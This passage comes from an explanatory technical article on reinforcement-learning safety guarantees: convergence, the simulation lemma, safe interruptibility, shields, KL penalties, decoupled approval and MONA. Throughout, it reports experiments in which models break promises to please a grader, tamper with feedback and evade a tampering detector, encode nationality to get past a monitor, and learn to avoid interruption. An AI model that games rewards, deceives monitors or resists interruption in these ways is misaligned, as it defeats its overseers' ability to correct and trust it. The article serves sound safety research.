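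They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed style as training went on, whichever authority opposed it. Their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others. Since quotation marks don't help complete any task, a model that cared only about the task would have no reason to follow the grader.

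Another experiment used documents about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high for the early checkpoint and 68 times as high for the late one. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so that checkpoint already behaved much as if the grader rewarded completion. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

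The right-hand column comes close to the choice in Turner's definition. The late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task done, and it kept its promise in 91% of runs, leaving the task unfinished. Given the other column, honesty alone can't explain this. A transcript that the researchers selected gives an even plainer example. After noticing data showing that a grader rewarded even numbers, the model disregarded a user's request for an odd one.

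Such choices weren't reliable, however. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints acted to suit the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. These results show that reward can become a substantial influence on a policy, more than Turner's essay would lead one to expect. They don't establish that reward is the primary goal, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases its grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

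Training a model to reward-hack strengthens the influence of its beliefs about the grader. The researchers compared two models that others had trained to reward-hack with their original versions. When the models chose between two ways of writing loops, beliefs about the grader shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the hacking version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. In all these tests, the models could follow the grader's supposed preferences but could not take control of the grading, so the results leave Cohen's last two assumptions untested.

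## Which guarantees of reinforcement learning still hold

A theorem applies to every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, whereas experimental results from one model may not hold for the next. But most reinforcement learning theorems assume that the environment's rules and the source of the reward lie outside the agent. That assumption is doubtful for a combined system, in which one model fills two or more of the roles of actor, simulator and judge.

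### Convergence to an optimal policy

Q-learning is a method that keeps a table with a number *Q*(*s*,*a*) for every state and action. The number estimates the return from taking *a* in *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, with reward *r* and next state *s*′, the method updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

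Here α is the learning rate. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, list conditions under which the table converges to the correct values with probability 1:

- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The learning rates for each entry shrink at a suitable speed, so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.
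- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

An agent that then picks the action with the highest entry is optimal, but only for the implemented reward. In the folder example, deleting all three files at once returns 3 and sorting them returns 2.71, so Q-learning converges on deletion. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about the method in general. Something outside the agent must also restore the example's folder after each episode, because no command brings deleted files back.

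If a frozen simulator and a frozen judge replace the machine and the script, the theorem still holds for the world they define. The agent converges to the best policy under the simulator's predictions and the judge's scores, including their errors. If training also changes the simulator or the judge, the rules are no longer fixed and the proof doesn't apply. Counting the weights as part of the state would make the rules fixed again, but training rarely returns to exactly the same weights. The agent then couldn't try every action in every state infinitely often, as the theorem requires.

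Language models also don't use tables. For policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, the standard results guarantee at most that training reaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer improve the score. The gridworld models that learned to walk into the water may have been near such a point, far below the best available score.

### What a small simulator error can cost

The simulation lemma bounds the damage from an imperfect simulator. It compares the value of one policy in the real environment, *V*, with its value in the simulator, *V̂*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual form for rewards between 0 and 1:

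$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward. ε_T is the largest L1 error in the transitions, which means adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state. An L1 error of 0.01 puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong states.

With a discount of 0.99, an L1 error of 0.01 and perfectly predicted rewards, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. Even with an almost perfect simulator, the estimated value of a policy may therefore be off by about half the highest possible value.

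Lobel and Parr show that the usual bound is too pessimistic, because it counts some of the misplaced probability more than once. The exact worst case is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

With the same numbers, the worst case is about 33. It occurs when a state actually earns 1 at every step forever, but the simulator predicts a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state that earns nothing. With a discount of 0.9, the worst case is 0.43 out of a possible 10, so most of the error comes from the long horizon.

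Designers usually want to know how much they lose by deploying the policy that did best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the value error. That limits the loss to 66 out of 100 with the exact bound and 99 with the usual one, so the usual bound rules out almost nothing.

The lemma compares two sets of fixed rules, regardless of which weights compute the predicted set, so it still holds for a combined system at any one moment in training. But ε_T must hold in every state and for every policy, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this maximum error is hard to achieve or assess in practice. The survey also describes a version that uses the average error on recorded data, but adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

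That extra term can be large. Suppose a simulator is wrong whenever a command would overwrite a file and right otherwise, and one in 1,000 recorded commands overwrites a file. Its measured accuracy is 99.9%. But if a new policy overwrites files with every second command, the simulator is wrong half the time. Optimisation tends to find such policies when the errors inflate the score, which is how false successes multiplied in the simulated shop.

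Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore train the simulator against the policy that exposes its errors most:

$$\min_{\hat M}\, \max_{\pi}\, \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

*M* is the real environment and *M̂* the simulator. Finding the worst policy is provably a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is a critic's measure of the simulator's error at each step. An adversary trained on that reward goes where the simulator is wrong, and the designers collect real data there and retrain the simulator. In control experiments, this method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Policies trained only in the resulting simulator came close to the best real performance.

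This objective ignores errors that don't affect returns. A simulator that leaves out the static on a background television can be perfect by this standard, and a wrong timestamp matters only if the task depends on it. The method needs real transitions to compare with the simulated ones, so a combined system without access to the real environment can't use it. The main analysis also assumes that the reward is known and fixed, so it doesn't cover a combined system that learns its own reward.

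### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to resist

Orseau and Armstrong ask how people can repeatedly stop a learning agent without giving it a reason to avoid being stopped. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers prefer the outdoor work.

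Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, rather than as an event in the environment. If *I*(*s*) says whether to interrupt in state *s*, and θ limits how often the interruption takes effect, the robot acts according to

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where π^INT is the policy it must follow while interrupted. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π still becomes optimal for a world without further interruptions. The limit θ stays below 1 during learning, so that the agent can explore, and rises towards 1 over time.

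Q-learning has this property because its update uses the best next action, even if the robot takes a different one. A forced return to the warehouse therefore doesn't lower the estimated value of going outside. Sarsa, a related method, uses the next action the robot takes, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

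It was left open in 2016 whether policy-search methods can have the property, and GRPO is one of these methods. Without a correction, GRPO would probably reproduce the warehouse problem, because it compares the rewards of whole rollouts, and outdoor rollouts earn less on average.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct and that the interruption mechanism works as specified. If a language model predicts its environment and its training transcripts include shutdowns, it may predict a shutdown as one more result of going outside. Planning with those predictions treats the interruption as part of the environment, which the theorem was designed to avoid.

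### Constraints and shields

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost signal *c* and a limit *d* on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

If each lost file adds 1 to the measured cost and the limit is 0, the policy that deletes all three files is no longer allowed, however well it scores. A solution to this problem keeps the measured cost within the limit. But if the tidying model reports how many files it lost, it can meet the limit by reporting none, just as it can raise a reward that it writes itself.

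A shield checks each action before the machine takes it and blocks those that could lead to a forbidden result. Its guarantee covers every policy, including one optimised to get round it, provided the shield's model of the relevant rules is right. A short program that refuses any move onto an existing file name meets this condition for overwriting. A shield that uses the tidying model to check whether a move is safe does not, because that model wrongly predicts that the machine keeps both files.

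Learned shields are also vulnerable to attack by the agent they restrain. Saunders and colleagues reported in 2018 that an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, give a reason to prefer shields that don't depend on the policy's cooperation. Suppose one email agent never forwards private messages, and another forwards them only when nobody is scoring its behaviour. If the two behave identically in every scored episode, any training objective computed from those episodes has the same value for both. The training data therefore can't establish which agent training has produced, but denying the agent permission to forward messages works in either case. This argument holds almost by definition, and it doesn't show that agents commonly comply only when scored. Baum and colleagues take no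 position on which policy training tends to favour.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers often penalise a model for moving away from a base policy, usually a model trained to imitate people. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a new policy π and a base policy β is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Divergence computed with natural logarithms is in nats. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, any policy that might take that action has infinite divergence from the base policy.

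*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out the weakness that the base policy only approximates the people it imitates. For example, office workers might never delete an invoice in some unusual situation, but an imitator with no data on that situation might give deletion a probability of 1%. A policy that always deletes the invoice would then diverge from the imitator by only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, although its divergence from the workers would be infinite.

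A general version has been proved for an ideal Bayesian imitator that, like AIXI, favours short programs. One of its hypotheses is that people behave normally until some event happens for the first time, and from then on maximise the agent's reward. No past data can refute this, because the event has never occurred. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the weight of the ordinary one. The agent can adopt the reward-maximising behaviour while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats in total, however long the behaviour continues.

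More training data barely helps. As data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

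With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to switch to silence. The student then went silent too, and staying silent used little more of the teacher's allowance. With 10 nats, the teacher switched to silence only some of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat teacher.

A budget of 10 nats allows the trained model to always show a behaviour that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the trained model was probably further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. The experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

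Cohen and colleagues also describe a base policy that would provide a guarantee. For each action, it uses the lowest probability assigned by any imitator that the data leave plausible. Suppose three imitators move a file with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 1, and delete it with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The combined policy moves the file with probability 0.8, never deletes it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. Provided the true demonstrator is among the plausible imitators, an agent that stays close to this policy is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the policy for a language model, and using it would reduce performance somewhat.

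In a combined system, penalizing the model's divergence on commands doesn't limit changes in its predictions or grades when those come from other prompts. A penalty measured from the previous policy, as in the sharpening theorem, allows unlimited drift over many updates.

### Why corrupted rewards can be impossible to learn from

The guarantees so far take the implemented reward as given or assume it is correct. Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent could learn the intended reward when the rewards it observes may be wrong. In their model, a corruption function maps each state's true reward to the observed one. In one of their examples, a household robot stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor, which gives it the maximum observed reward.

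If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent is guaranteed to do well. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward *x* becomes 1 − *x* and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both, and its true rewards over *t* steps, added across the two worlds, total *t*.

Suppose policies can earn between 10 and 90 over 100 steps in one world, and therefore also in its mirror world. A policy that earns 90 in one world earns 10 in the other, 80 short of the best possible there. A policy that earns 50 in both falls 40 short in each. In general, any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

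Everitt and colleagues construct environments where reinforcement learning can fail even though only two states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and high rewards are common. An agent that maximises observed reward may settle in a corrupt state forever. So may a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, because it has no data that would reveal which states are corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step.

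Decoupled feedback solves this problem by letting the agent learn about the reward of a state while it is in a different state. Suppose there are two rooms, and at most one of them distorts the feedback received there. In both rooms, the agent is told that room 1 is worth 0 and room 2 is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both rooms would have to be distorting feedback, so both values must be right. An ordinary agent learns about each room only while it is in that room, so it can't rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

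More generally, suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can get feedback about each state from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. With *q* = 3, seven states are enough, because at least four of the seven reports are correct and agree. If the agent uses this information well, its average loss per step approaches zero over time.

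This proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives feedback. Everitt and colleagues note that a supervisor's mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. A model that judges its own work is closer to that case. It has the same blind spots everywhere, so seven of its reports may all contain the same error.

### Feedback on actions the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a training method. A supervisor scores how good an action would be in the current state, counting its later consequences. In each state *s*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, *a*, and asks for approval of the other, *k*. The update is

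$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where *d̃* is the approval as it reaches the agent, after any tampering. Only *k* becomes more or less likely, and the tampering came from *a*.

Suppose the tidying model is equally likely to sort a file, which the supervisor scores 1, or to edit the score file, which the supervisor scores 0 but which adds 100 to the next score. With ordinary approval, sorting earns a score of 1 and editing earns 100. With decoupled approval, the model edits the score file during half of all queries, whichever action the query is about, which adds 50 on average. A query about sorting therefore returns 51 on average and one about editing returns 50. The difference is 1, the same as it would be without tampering.

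The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. Tampering then doesn't change the expected update. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. An action may raise only its own score, for example by persuading the supervisor that editing score files is good.

The experiments took place in a simulated 3D world that *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes. The world has no protected channel for feedback. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. Its task is to collect apples, including a large one behind a door. The table shows the true return, and an episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

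| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

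The last row shows how often agents disturb the blocks when they gain nothing by it, and decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. However, most of the improvement over standard training came with ordinary approval, before any decoupling. Approval also gave the agents better information, since it came from a network already trained on the true rewards. Comparing decoupled approval with ordinary approval is therefore fairer than comparing it with standard training, and the gap between the two kinds of approval is much larger than the variation between the two runs of each method.

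A penalty can teach an agent to evade detection rather than stop the penalized behavior. The detector caught every episode in which an agent trained without it tampered. The agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues assume that the approver judges accurately. In a combined system, the approver may share weights with the policy. An update that makes the model more lenient about editing then raises the scores of edits but not of other actions, which is a kind of corruption the proof assumes does not occur. A separate, frozen approver comes closer to meeting the assumption.

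### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

In the apple world, agents trained on approval alone tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Approval already counts long-term consequences, so the agents maximise only the next score and gain nothing from setting up later tampering. *MONA* builds on this by adding an overseer's approval to the immediate reward. The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. Three experiments compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same feedback.

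In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests and then a program to pass them. The model earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on better, hidden tests. The short-sighted model earned less of the implemented reward but wrote better programs.

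In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the summaries came to reveal nationality through their tone. The same finances sounded reassuring for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one, and the monitor almost never objected. The short-sighted model got about the best score possible without using nationality.

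The last experiment uses a small grid with a hole, two boxes and a camera. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go into the hole. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box so that it can score twice. A short-sighted agent given good approval pushes in one box, as intended. With noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but over a range of planning horizons it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

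The protection depends on where approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a frozen copy of the model got when it finished the task. The policy learned to pass nationality to that copy through the tone of the summary, and the hacking returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how far approval can depend on outcomes. If it depends on them entirely, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

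This matters for combined systems because a simulator makes it easy to base approval on outcomes. A judge that scores an action by simulating the rest of the task repeats the loan experiment with predicted outcomes instead of real ones, and would probably allow the same failure. The judge has to assess whether the plan makes sense without seeing its score.

The method does not prevent single-step hacking, such as inflating a grade. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that only lists the expected answers. Removing an incentive from training also does not remove a habit the model acquired elsewhere.

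The method can also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so a system trained with this method would be unlikely to learn it. The researchers advised against using the method on the systems of January 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They intended it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate from the results.

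### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | What the proof gives | Where it relies on the line between agent and environment | What remains in a combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence of Q-learning | An optimal policy for the implemented reward | Fixed dynamics and reward, and endless visits to every state | With a frozen simulator and judge, the best policy for their version of the task; with changing ones, no guarantee |
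| Simulation lemma | A limit on the error in a policy's value | A fixed real environment to measure the simulator against | The bound holds for each snapshot, but old data don't establish the error for a new policy |
| Safe interruptibility | Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid interruptions | Interruptions change the policy and leave the environment alone | No proof for GRPO; a learned world model may treat interruptions as ordinary events |
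| Constraints and shields | Limited measured cost, or no forbidden action | A cost signal or safety model that the agent can't influence | Full strength if the check is separate and correct; little if the model checks itself |
| Closeness to a base policy | Limited divergence from that policy | A fixed base policy that is itself trustworthy | Weak protection in new situations, and none for outputs the penalty doesn't cover |
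| Decoupled feedback | The true reward, despite some corrupt states | Errors depend on where the agent is, and enough reports are sound | Holds with independent sources; repeated self-judgements may share one error |
| Decoupled approval | No expected gain from tampering | Tampering affects the scores of all actions equally | Plausible with a separate approver; fails if training makes the judge favour particular actions |
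| Short-sighted optimisation with approval | No incentive to set up later hacking | Approval doesn't depend on outcomes the agent can influence | Multi-step protection if the judge doesn't score simulated outcomes; single-step hacking remains |
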